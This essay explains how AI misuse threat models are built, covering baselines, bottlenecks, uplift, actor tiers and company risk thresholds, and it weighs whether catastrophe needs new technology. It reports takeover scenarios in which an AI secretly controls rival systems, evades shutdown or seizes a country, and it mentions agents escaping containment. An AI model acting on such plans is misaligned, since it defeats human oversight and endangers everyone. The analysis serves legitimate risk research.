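# Does AI-Enabled Catastrophe Need New Technology? Threat Models Built on What Attacks Require

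## What a threat model of AI misuse has to show

Threat modelling of AI misuse is the study of how people could use artificial intelligence to cause serious harm, including who they would be, what steps they would take, what they would need and how much damage would follow. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers do this work, mostly on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks. They disagree on the basic question of whether AI, when it contributes to a catastrophe, supplies a new means of harm or makes an old one available to more people.

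A 2017 case that did not involve AI shows how far apart those two things can be. The US National Security Agency had developed a set of very powerful exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (malicious programs that spread between computers on their own). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this "an unusual natural experiment" and puts the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The exploits were the hardest part of both attacks, and they already existed before the leak gave other attackers access to them.

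WannaCry is a clearer example than NotPetya. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine, and Russia is one of the few states with the strongest hacking programmes, so it might have carried out the attack without the leak. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea, which Halstead and Righetti rank one level lower.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

Halstead and Righetti use "threat model" to mean a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, and of how large or likely that harm might be. They start from something an AI system can do and trace its effects through society, where anyone might be a victim. They distinguish this from the term's original, narrower meaning in computer security, which concerns protecting a particular target. A hospital's threat model in that sense lists the people who might attack its records, the routes they could take and the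 defences on those routes.

Both meanings appear in AI policy, sometimes within one document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling in its glossary as a process to identify vulnerabilities in an AI model or system and anticipate its misuse, but its chapter on risk management describes it more broadly as mapping how AI-related risks may materialise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also uses the broader meaning in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

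A developer could find every trick that makes its chatbot answer forbidden questions, and so have a good threat model in the security sense, without knowing whether the answers would help anyone carry out an attack.

### Known or novel means, existing or new access

A known threat is a harm whose means already exist and have been shown to work, even if few people can use them, while a novel threat has no working precedent. Threats also differ in access, meaning whether the particular attacker could already have carried out the attack without AI. Either answer is possible for both known and novel threats, which gives four combinations.

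| | Known means | Novel means |
|---|---|---|
| Existing access | A fraud gang that already sends phishing emails uses AI to send more of them | A skilled laboratory uses AI to design a virus that it could already have built, had it known the design |
| New access | Attackers who could not write a top-grade exploit get hold of one, as with WannaCry | A person with no training in biology uses AI to design and make a new harmful agent |

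Nobody has access to something that does not exist yet, so in the right-hand column "existing access" means that the attacker already has the skills, staff and equipment to carry out the work and lacks only the idea or the design.

There is plenty of evidence for the left-hand column. Bengio and colleagues judge it very likely that AI has contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, both of which criminals used long before chatbots. They are more cautious about AI's overall contribution to the theft of data and passwords, but they add that some of the attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without it. AI gives those attackers new access to known means, as the Shadow Brokers did for others. As of February 2026, they found that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack rather than created new kinds.

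The right-hand column has less evidence behind it. Researchers have used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues describe as the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not humans, so the experiment shows that AI can contribute something new to a capable team but leaves open whether the same approach would yield a weapon. The last cell, the untrained person, sounds the most alarming but has the least evidence. The evidence there is only a trend, in which developers are adding chat interfaces to biological and chemical design software so that people without expertise can operate it. There is little research on how much this widens access. AI-generated designs also often fail to work as intended, so someone would still need a laboratory to find the ones that do.

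Industry documents tend to pair known means with amateurs and novel means with experts. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples of a harmful pathway, known chemical weapons in the hands of low- and moderate-skilled actors and novel biological weapons in the hands of high-skilled ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers and finds the same pairing in one, Anthropic's policy from April 2026. Anthropic has since revised its threshold for novel weapons. The pairing is a reasonable guess about where the danger lies, but the novelty of the means and the skill of the actor are separate variables. Pairing them this way leaves out two of the four combinations: experts who use AI to do a known thing faster, and amateurs with a new weapon.

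Sorting real cases takes some judgement, because almost anything is new if described in enough detail. The test is whether someone would still have to show that such a thing can work. A worm that exploits a new zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, belongs with the known threats. Its code has no exact precedent, but attackers have used zero-days for decades, and the worm could do just what WannaCry did. An AI-altered version of a natural toxin is harder to place. Someone would have to show that the altered version works, and Bengio and colleagues note that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it difficult for researchers to find out.

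Access can shrink as well as grow. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005. According to Halstead and Righetti, most of them can no longer do this because security has improved, even though the idea of a worm is well known.

### From baseline to damage

Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. Software that finds security flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool built to make molecules less toxic, so that it made them more toxic instead. A dangerous-looking capability is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself. A threat model has to supply the rest of the argument, in parts that build on one another.

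A threat model begins with a baseline, the tools an actor is assumed to have without the AI system being judged. In many experiments the baseline is ordinary internet access. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, uses attackers who make little or no use of AI. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds to that baseline. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because a chatbot may add a good deal for someone who has only a search engine but almost nothing for someone who has already downloaded a comparable model.

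A threat model next has to set out the steps of the attack and identify the bottleneck, which is the step that most limits an actor's chance of completing the whole. Some steps are much harder than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack has five steps, and that an attacker who reaches a step has a 90% chance of completing it if it is one of the four easy ones and a 1% chance if it is the hard one. The chance of completing all five is about 0.7%. If AI makes the four easy steps certain, that chance rises to 1%. If AI instead raises the chance at the hard step to 50%, it rises to about 33%. An AI system can therefore help an attacker at most steps and make almost no difference to the outcome.

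Researchers use the word "bottleneck" in slightly different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, treats any stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker as a bottleneck. Murray and colleagues describe the study's cut-off as a tenth of the attack's total resources. By that standard, one attack can have several bottlenecks. Halstead and Righetti argue that worms like WannaCry have only one, which is developing the exploit.

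A threat model also has to show what resources each step requires: money, people, time, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. Resources determine who can attempt the attack, so analysts sort attackers into actor tiers, defined by skill, money, staff, time and infrastructure. A widely used scale from RAND, a US research organisation, has five levels of hacking operation. The lowest is roughly one person with some professional experience, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is a thousand specialists with years to spend and up to $1 billion. Zhang would go further and rate attackers separately on six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field and time horizon. The proposal responds to a fair complaint that developers' policies use phrases such as "well-resourced" without defining them, which makes a test designed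 around such an attacker hard to interpret.

Measuring uplift makes sense only after specifying a baseline, a list of steps and a type of attacker. Uplift is how much AI raises an actor's chance of success, or lowers the cost, compared with the same actor without it. The usual method is to compare how well two similar groups do the same task, one with the AI system and one without. Rodriguez and colleagues separate two forms. Capability uplift lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, which is new access in the table's terms. Throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks, and can help people who already had access. They list novel risks from autonomous systems as a separate category, though a novel attack could also involve either form of uplift.

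The security company Irregular makes a similar division in *Threat Models*, a grid that crosses the attacker's expertise with the kind of help AI gives. AI that adds expertise lets a cybercrime organisation reach hardened targets, while AI that adds scale lets it do more of the targeted phishing it could already do. Bengio and colleagues report that, for biological and chemical weapons, it is still disputed whether AI mostly makes experts more efficient or mostly enables novices.

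Most people who could carry out an attack do not want to, so a threat model also needs the number of willing actors. From a small survey, Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyist hackers worldwide, between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals, and about five states in the top tier. These figures are rough, but they suggest that if a capability spreads from the top tier to individual professionals, the number of actors who might decide to use it grows by a factor of thousands. Even if only a very small fraction of them were willing, they could outnumber the original holders.

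Damage comes last. Murray and colleagues combine it with the earlier parts by estimating four quantities: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. In the simplest version, one multiplies them:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten criminal groups each make two attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and causing $100 million of damage. They succeed once a year on average, so the expected annual damage is $100 million. If AI doubles the number of attempts these groups can make, the expected damage rises to $200 million. If AI instead brings in ninety weaker groups, each making two attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, they add $180 million, for a total of $280 million. If AI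 adds no groups but gives the original ten a new kind of attack that does ten times the damage, the total is $1 billion.

The disagreement about new technology is largely about which factor in the arithmetic limits the total harm. People who think a catastrophe requires a means nobody has yet are claiming that the known means do too little damage per success, however many people obtain them. People who worry about access think that a few of the known means are already destructive enough, and that the total has stayed low because few actors have been both capable and willing.

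## The dispute over whether catastrophe needs technology that does not yet exist

In much of the argument about new technology, the attacker is the AI itself, rather than the fraud gangs and hacking groups of ordinary threat models. This AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reach them more easily without people in the way. Some scenarios involve a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking. It would start out as software on other people's computers, and writers disagree about what it would need to defeat humanity from there. Part of the argument also applies to human attackers, because an AI that could invent a weapon for itself could also invent one for its user.

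### Nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gives the best-known scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. An AI orders custom-made proteins over the internet and pays or persuades an unwitting person to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning a superintelligence could do at least this much and might well find something better.

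The machines would let an attacker do without power stations, factories and human staff. They would also multiply quickly, and nobody would detect them in advance. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that a capable enough AI would find some way to stop depending on human infrastructure. He uses nanotechnology as the example because he thinks detailed analysis has already shown that it is physically possible.

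The foundation Open Philanthropy, however, found "little consensus" on whether atomically precise manufacturing, the general name for building things atom by atom, is feasible. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, a physicist who simulates very small structures, looked for the research behind Yudkowsky's scenario and found that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" himself. The closest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, an attempt to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place with a tool instead of letting them collide at random, as in ordinary chemistry. A group called the Nanofactory Collaboration took this up in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

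The group's first task was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. A tool that small cannot grip its load, so it has to bond to it chemically and then break the bond at the right moment. In one of the group's simulations, tools fused together if they met, and a tool usually pulled the carbon off the surface when it withdrew. The better of the two designs failed four times out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe, and no laboratory ever settled whether it would work. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only experimental group involved, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. Without good images the team could not have known whether it had placed an atom, so it switched to silicon. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s. At the current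 rate of research, titotal guesses, nanofactories of this kind are at least sixty years away, if they ever arrive.

This history is good evidence that one route is very hard for a small, underfunded group of humans, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. titotal limited the analysis to the next decade or so and assumed no runaway growth in AI. A commenter on titotal's post asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a whole country working for them. The commenter gave a 50% chance to some very powerful kind of nanofactory and only 5% to one made of diamondoid. titotal put diamondoid at 10% or less, but was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle. Both said they were guessing.

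The commenter and titotal roughly agree about what physics allows but disagree about how quickly laboratory work could proceed. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because an AI that relies on human staff works at their pace, and an AI that wants to replace them must first build an automated laboratory, which could take years. The commenter thinks that superintelligences could direct human workers much faster than people direct themselves, and could have the laboratory running in a year or two. Yudkowsky also replied that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, since the word "diamondoid" distracts people. The new term is not much clearer because, as titotal pointed out, covalent bonds already hold every existing bacterium together.

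### Known weapons and large numbers

"Stuxnet, not Skynet", a forum essay, argues that the case for AI catastrophe does not depend on nanotechnology. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and Skynet is the AI in the *Terminator* films. According to the essay, drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots, with fairly straightforward improvements, would be enough for an AI that was good at strategy. Humans needed no special weapon to kill about 80% of the world's chimpanzees in roughly a century, mostly through hunting, disease and the loss of forests. In the essay's scenario, an AI becomes the trusted adviser of an AI company, secretly gains control of rival companies' systems, and supplies a stream of profitable inventions. It waits until robots run the economy and the armed forces. By then it could cause a catastrophe in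 many ways, and the essay's argument does not depend much on which one it uses.

The scenario needs no exotic weapon, but it still depends on novel technology, if a technology counts as novel until someone shows that it can work. Nobody has yet shown that robots can run and repair a whole industrial economy, or that a superhuman strategist can be built. The essay's comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs has a similar weakness, because steel and gunpowder were ordinary to the Spanish but the Aztecs had never faced them.

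Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes do with less. He assumes AIs that are only about as able as a person working from a computer, and argues that they could win by numbers. Developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it, so by the time they finish training they have the hardware to run a great many:

number of copies that can run for a year = computing power used in training ÷ computing power one copy uses in a year

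Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of such an AI if it arrives around 2036, based on figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers, recruit human allies and develop weapons somewhere safe from shutdown.

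The result depends heavily on the ratio. If one copy needs ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there are a tenth as many copies. It depends even more on coordination. Karnofsky asks only whether AIs would win if they all worked together against humanity, and leaves for other essays whether they would want to. A hundred million AIs working for rival companies and governments are not a unified force, and in the exchange about nanotechnology, titotal doubted that even superintelligences would stay loyal to each other. Coordination is less of an obstacle for a human attacker, because the copies only have to follow one person's instructions. Staff numbers are one of the main differences between a lone hacker and a state programme, and AI copies could make up part of that difference without any new weapon.

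### Killing, taking power and running an economy

These scenarios mix up three goals an attacker might have, each of which requires different means: killing a great many people, taking power, and keeping an economy running afterwards.

Killing millions of people needs no new technology, since nuclear weapons can already do it. Killing everyone is much harder, and the method usually proposed is biological. One reader of "Stuxnet, not Skynet" wrote that any competent virologist could make a contagious, highly lethal virus that vaccines would not stop. Another replied that this is wrong. Nobody can be confident how an altered virus will behave until it has spread among real hosts, and getting several properties right together is far harder than getting one right. A released virus also keeps evolving in ways the attacker cannot control. People stop travelling and meeting when a disease is very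 deadly, which makes it harder for the virus to reach the last survivors.

Neither reader offered data, but the second has the better argument when the attacker needs a particular result. That argument is much less reassuring when the attacker would settle for an uncontrolled epidemic, because an unpredictable weapon, though a bad way to kill everyone, could still kill millions.

Taking power requires living people who obey, so mass killing would mostly get in the way. Police officers arrest someone because a computer shows a warrant, and most employees do what their managers tell them. An AI, or a person using one, that gained control of the right institutions could rule through them with very few weapons. Money, blackmail, rigged elections and coups are all known ways to gain that control.

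An AI needs to keep an economy running mainly if it wants to outlive humanity. It would need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people now provide. Another forum post considers a world without nanotechnology or superintelligence and concludes that an AI could still kill everyone and survive, but only after building a robotic infrastructure that works without humans. In this scenario, the AI secretly takes over one country, then builds robots that build more robots until they rival the world economy. The post's guess is that this might take about a year. It identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and acknowledges that the project would be hard to hide.

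Readers argued about how small the infrastructure could be. Some thought a few robots could keep running on the remains of civilisation, since solar panels last for decades. Others expected each generation of improvised robots to be less reliable than the one before. Chips look like a tighter limit than power. But human manufacturers choose methods that are cheap at large scale, and an AI might use a much slower and simpler way of making chips.

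Nanotechnology is so important in Yudkowsky's scenario because it would both kill people and replace the economy. But as titotal noted, it cannot explain humanity's defeat if the AI could develop it only afterwards. Most of these requirements don't apply to human attackers. A terrorist group that wants mass death does not need to run the world's chip factories afterwards, and a government that wants power needs the population alive. So even if extinction is infeasible without new technology, that is very little evidence about whether a human attacker could cause a catastrophe.

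### Limits set by the physical world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but doubt that this ability will quickly turn into power, whatever weapon is involved. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that it depends on things that develop more slowly. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because they practised on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. Much of what organisations know is also tacit, and societies will not allow unlimited experiments on people to speed up research.

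Some of these limits come from caution. Hospitals and car makers hold back because they would take the blame for an accident. An attacker has no regulator to satisfy and may not care who gets hurt in a test, so caution slows attacks much less than it slows products. Other limits are physical. Cells take time to grow, parts take time to arrive, and an experiment has to finish before anyone can learn from it. These physical limits apply to attackers too, and a secret project is further hampered because it cannot recruit openly or ask a supplier for help.

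The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes both the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react to effects nobody foresaw. Their view therefore allows for novel threats, but implies that people would usually have time to respond.

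### A floor without a ceiling

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that deeper understanding of the world keeps producing technologies with more power to improve it and to damage it. An attacker with access to new means has not lost the old ones, so

greatest harm possible with known and new means ≥ greatest harm possible with known means

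Known technology therefore sets a lower bound on what a capable actor could do. People sometimes treat it as an upper bound, concluding that an outcome cannot happen because no known weapon is sufficient to cause it. That conclusion follows only if nothing new will ever work better.

The lower bound holds only for an actor who can get and use the known means, which most people cannot. It also assumes that defences stay fixed, but they can improve, as they did against the large computer worms that hobbyists used to release. Finally, it describes what someone could do, which may be far from what anyone is likely to do.

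Yudkowsky's lower bound, by contrast, rests on nanotechnology that nobody has demonstrated. If that nanotechnology turns out not to work, this bound fails. Known weapons give a lower bound that is more certain but less severe. They are enough to support a warning about mass death, but not, by themselves, the claim that everyone could die without warning.

An upper bound would need a different kind of evidence. In the discussion under titotal's post, one reader asked what could count against a claim about superintelligence, apart from the physical difficulty of the task. Another replied that physical arguments are the right ones to make if they are general enough. For example, they can rule out an AI crashing the moon into the Earth. A calculation showing that some class of chemical reactions needs more energy than any small device can store would rule out every machine that depended on those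 reactions, however clever its designer, but a list of the problems human researchers ran into would not.

People who build threat models fairly complain that they cannot calculate the expected harm from an unspecified new weapon, because nobody has described its steps, bottleneck, price or damage. No observation can count against such a weapon either, because if one proposed weapon fails, its supporters can say that the AI would have thought of a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

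The usual reply to the objection that nobody can name the attack is that a beginner playing a chess champion cannot say which move will win, but should still expect to lose. The comparison slightly overstates the pessimists' case, because the champion has a record of beating beginners and both players know all the rules. But failing to name the winning move is weak evidence of safety, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable novel attack exists, and that analysts would miss it 90% of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 47%. If they knew the field well enough to miss it only 20% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 17%. A failed search is therefore stronger evidence of safety for well-explored technologies than for unexplored ones, though it never raises the chance that an attack exists.

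Whether a prediction sounds absurd is also a poor guide to whether it will come true. "Stuxnet, not Skynet" quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson among the sceptics who wanted to hear exactly how AI would kill everyone, though one reader objected that he was asking about the next models, not superintelligence. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI agents were escaping containment, conspiring to hack websites, and solving major mathematical problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". Believers have made the opposite mistake of expecting technology too early. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

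### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI's mathematical results in 2026 ended the argument that it only recombines what people already know and so could not supply a novel means of anything. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about functions connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

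Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it from an n × n grid must grow faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent, and OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker exp((log n)^(5/4)). The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either minimum.

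Most experts already believed both statements, so only the proofs were new. Still, specialists had looked for such proofs for decades without finding them, and their failure turned out to be weak evidence that no proof existed.

All of these results come from a field where a computer can check the answer, which makes an AI's search much faster. Suppose only one of 10,000 equally promising ideas works, and the only way to find it is to test them. If each test takes a minute, one computer can get through all 10,000 in a week. If each test is a two-week experiment, one laboratory would need about 385 years, and a hundred laboratories would need nearly four. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a better AI would start with better ideas and learn from its failures. But it would still have to wait for some experiments, and nobody knows how many a new weapon or a nanofactory would take.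 The Nottingham team had this problem with diamond, since it could not see whether an attempt had worked.

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) shows the same contrast in its list of results from ten days in November, including a "machine-verified proof" of the Riemann Hypothesis and a "candidate framework" for combining gravity with quantum theory. A computer can check whether a theory of gravity is consistent, but finding out whether it is true requires observation.

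Yudkowsky has a good counterexample in protein folding, which here means predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Critics of his scenario used to doubt that even a superintelligence could do this, and most stopped raising the objection after the AI system AlphaFold 2 appeared. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that people had worked out by experiment over decades. AI can skip many new experiments when it has such a collection to learn from, but none exists for self-replicating machines or for how an altered virus would spread among people.

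Software ideas, like mathematical ones, can be tested without physical experiments. An attacker who thinks a program has a flaw can test an exploit thousands of times on their own copy without anyone noticing, and AI systems already find many real flaws. If AI does give attackers something new, it will probably do so in cyberattacks before biology or manufacturing.

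## Choosing the baseline, and how company thresholds use it

Measuring uplift requires choosing what to compare the AI system with. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with AI models that are already public, and 6% with a company's new model.

uplift = chance of success with the new model ÷ chance of success with the baseline

The new model's uplift is 3-fold compared with the tools of 2021, but only 1.2-fold compared with the public models. Both figures are correct, so anyone can make the model look more dangerous or safer by choosing the baseline.

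Expected damage depends on how many attempts succeed, so an uplift ratio means little without the starting chance of success. The difference between the two chances can matter more than their ratio. An AI system that raises the chance from one in a million to ten in a million has a tenfold uplift but adds only nine successes per million attempts. One that raises it from 40% to 50% has a 1.25-fold uplift but adds 100,000 successes per million attempts.

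Showing that a model can do something harmful provides neither figure. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about misuse: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. The second question requires a baseline, because an attacker's reason to use the system depends on how much better it is than other methods, including people doing the work themselves. A chatbot may write convincing phishing emails, but a gang that already has a fluent writer gains little from it except speed.

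### Four possible baselines

The table adds two more baselines to the example, again with invented figures.

| Baseline | Chance of success without the new model | Uplift from the new model (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 3-fold |
| Today's internet without AI | 2.5% | 2.4-fold |
| AI models already public | 5% | 1.2-fold |
| A human expert's help | 20% | 0.3-fold |

Using a past year as the baseline keeps results from different years comparable and counts everything AI has contributed since then. But nobody can run the experiment properly, because that would mean giving a control group the internet of 2021. Software, laboratory prices and defences have also changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI, and anyone comparing the years carelessly would attribute those changes to AI.

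Today's internet without AI is an easier baseline to test, because researchers can give it to the control group. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so that group may get AI help anyway, which would make the measured uplift too small.

Comparing a new model with public ones suits a company that is deciding whether to release it and wants to know what it would add. Whether the public models will stay public also matters. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, this makes biological and cyber misuse of models on company servers relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before anything larger. This is more reassuring about hacking, where attackers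 make many attempts, than about biology, where the first misuse anyone notices could be an outbreak.

An expert's help is a different kind of baseline. Most would-be attackers have no expert to help them, so a model can be dangerous even if it is much less helpful than an expert. A model that matched an expert would be alarming, because anyone with access to it would have expert help.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, uses three of these baselines in two tiers of biological risk. A model belongs in Tier 1 if it has minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The examples for Tier 2 include information similar to what a person would get by talking to experts. Search engines have improved since 2021, so one model could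 fit the descriptions of both tiers.

### Marginal risk, step by step

The best-known procedure for comparing AI with what already exists comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They wrote it for the dispute over open models, which anyone can download and modify. People who wanted to restrict these models pointed to harmful things they could do. Kapoor and Bommasani wanted to know how much of that was already possible with closed models or a web search. Their procedure has six steps, illustrated here with phishing:

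1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. A criminal gang, for example, might use an open model to write emails that trick office workers into giving up their passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this phishing happens without open models.
3. Look at the existing defences, such as spam filters and login systems that require more than a password.
4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk, meaning how much more harm the gang could do with the model, given those defences.
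5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, perhaps by retraining the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Researchers who skip to the fourth step can easily overestimate the risk. If a login system stops the gang from using a stolen password, a better email adds very little risk, however many more people it fools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. People sometimes misread this as a finding that the risk was small.

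### How small increases add up

The procedure compares a technology with whatever exists at the time, so the baseline keeps changing. Suppose companies release five models in succession, and each multiplies an attacker's chance of success by 1.25. Starting from 2%, the chance rises to 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9%, 4.9% and finally 6.1%.

1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 3.05

The risk has tripled, although each increase looked small. Suppose each company adds safeguards only if its model raises the risk by at least half. If the companies compare each model with the previous one, this rule never takes effect, so it sets no limit on the total increase. If they compare each model with the tools of 2021, the rule takes effect at the second release, when the risk reaches 1.56 times its 2021 level.

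Anthropic released two generations of models about ten weeks apart, judging by the dates on its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that pace, a single company would make five releases in less than a year.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose that in the same month five companies release equally capable models, any one of which would raise the attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6%. Each company would find a 3-fold uplift over 2021, but if one withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the risk would stay the same. Adding up the five companies' figures would count the same increase five times.

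The fixed baseline is therefore better for measuring how much AI has changed the risk. The moving baseline is better for estimating what a single company could achieve by holding back, so a company deciding alone has a fair reason to look at it. A government that can set one rule for all five companies should use the fixed baseline, because it can prevent the whole increase in risk.

### What OpenAI counts as new

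OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on severe risks from its models. The April 2025 version lists five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
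- **Severe:** the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently cause the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

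Three areas of capability qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

A known weapon counts as "net new" if AI makes it available to people who could not have made it before, or makes it much cheaper. In the terms used earlier, new access to known means is enough. Read literally, the criterion is very easy to meet, because cutting the cost of an attack by a tenth produces an outcome that was impossible "for that cost". Which threats qualify therefore depends mostly on the other criteria, especially severity.

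NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion in damage, which would not meet the severity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It would easily exceed the much lower threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The lower threshold is tied to legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

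Nuclear weapons are on a separate list of areas for further research. They are destructive enough, but OpenAI points out that builders also need fissile material, specialised equipment and classified knowledge. A chatbot that explained the physics perfectly would not remove those obstacles. OpenAI also notes that nobody can fully study the threat outside classified settings.

### High and Critical thresholds

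OpenAI sets two levels of capability for each tracked category. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with that capability. A Critical capability creates a real risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with "no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and commits to halting development until it has specified them.

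| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of "a regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention |
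| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from only a high-level goal |

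Here, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and help is "counterfactual" if the person would not have had it otherwise. OpenAI's example of a novel threat is one comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

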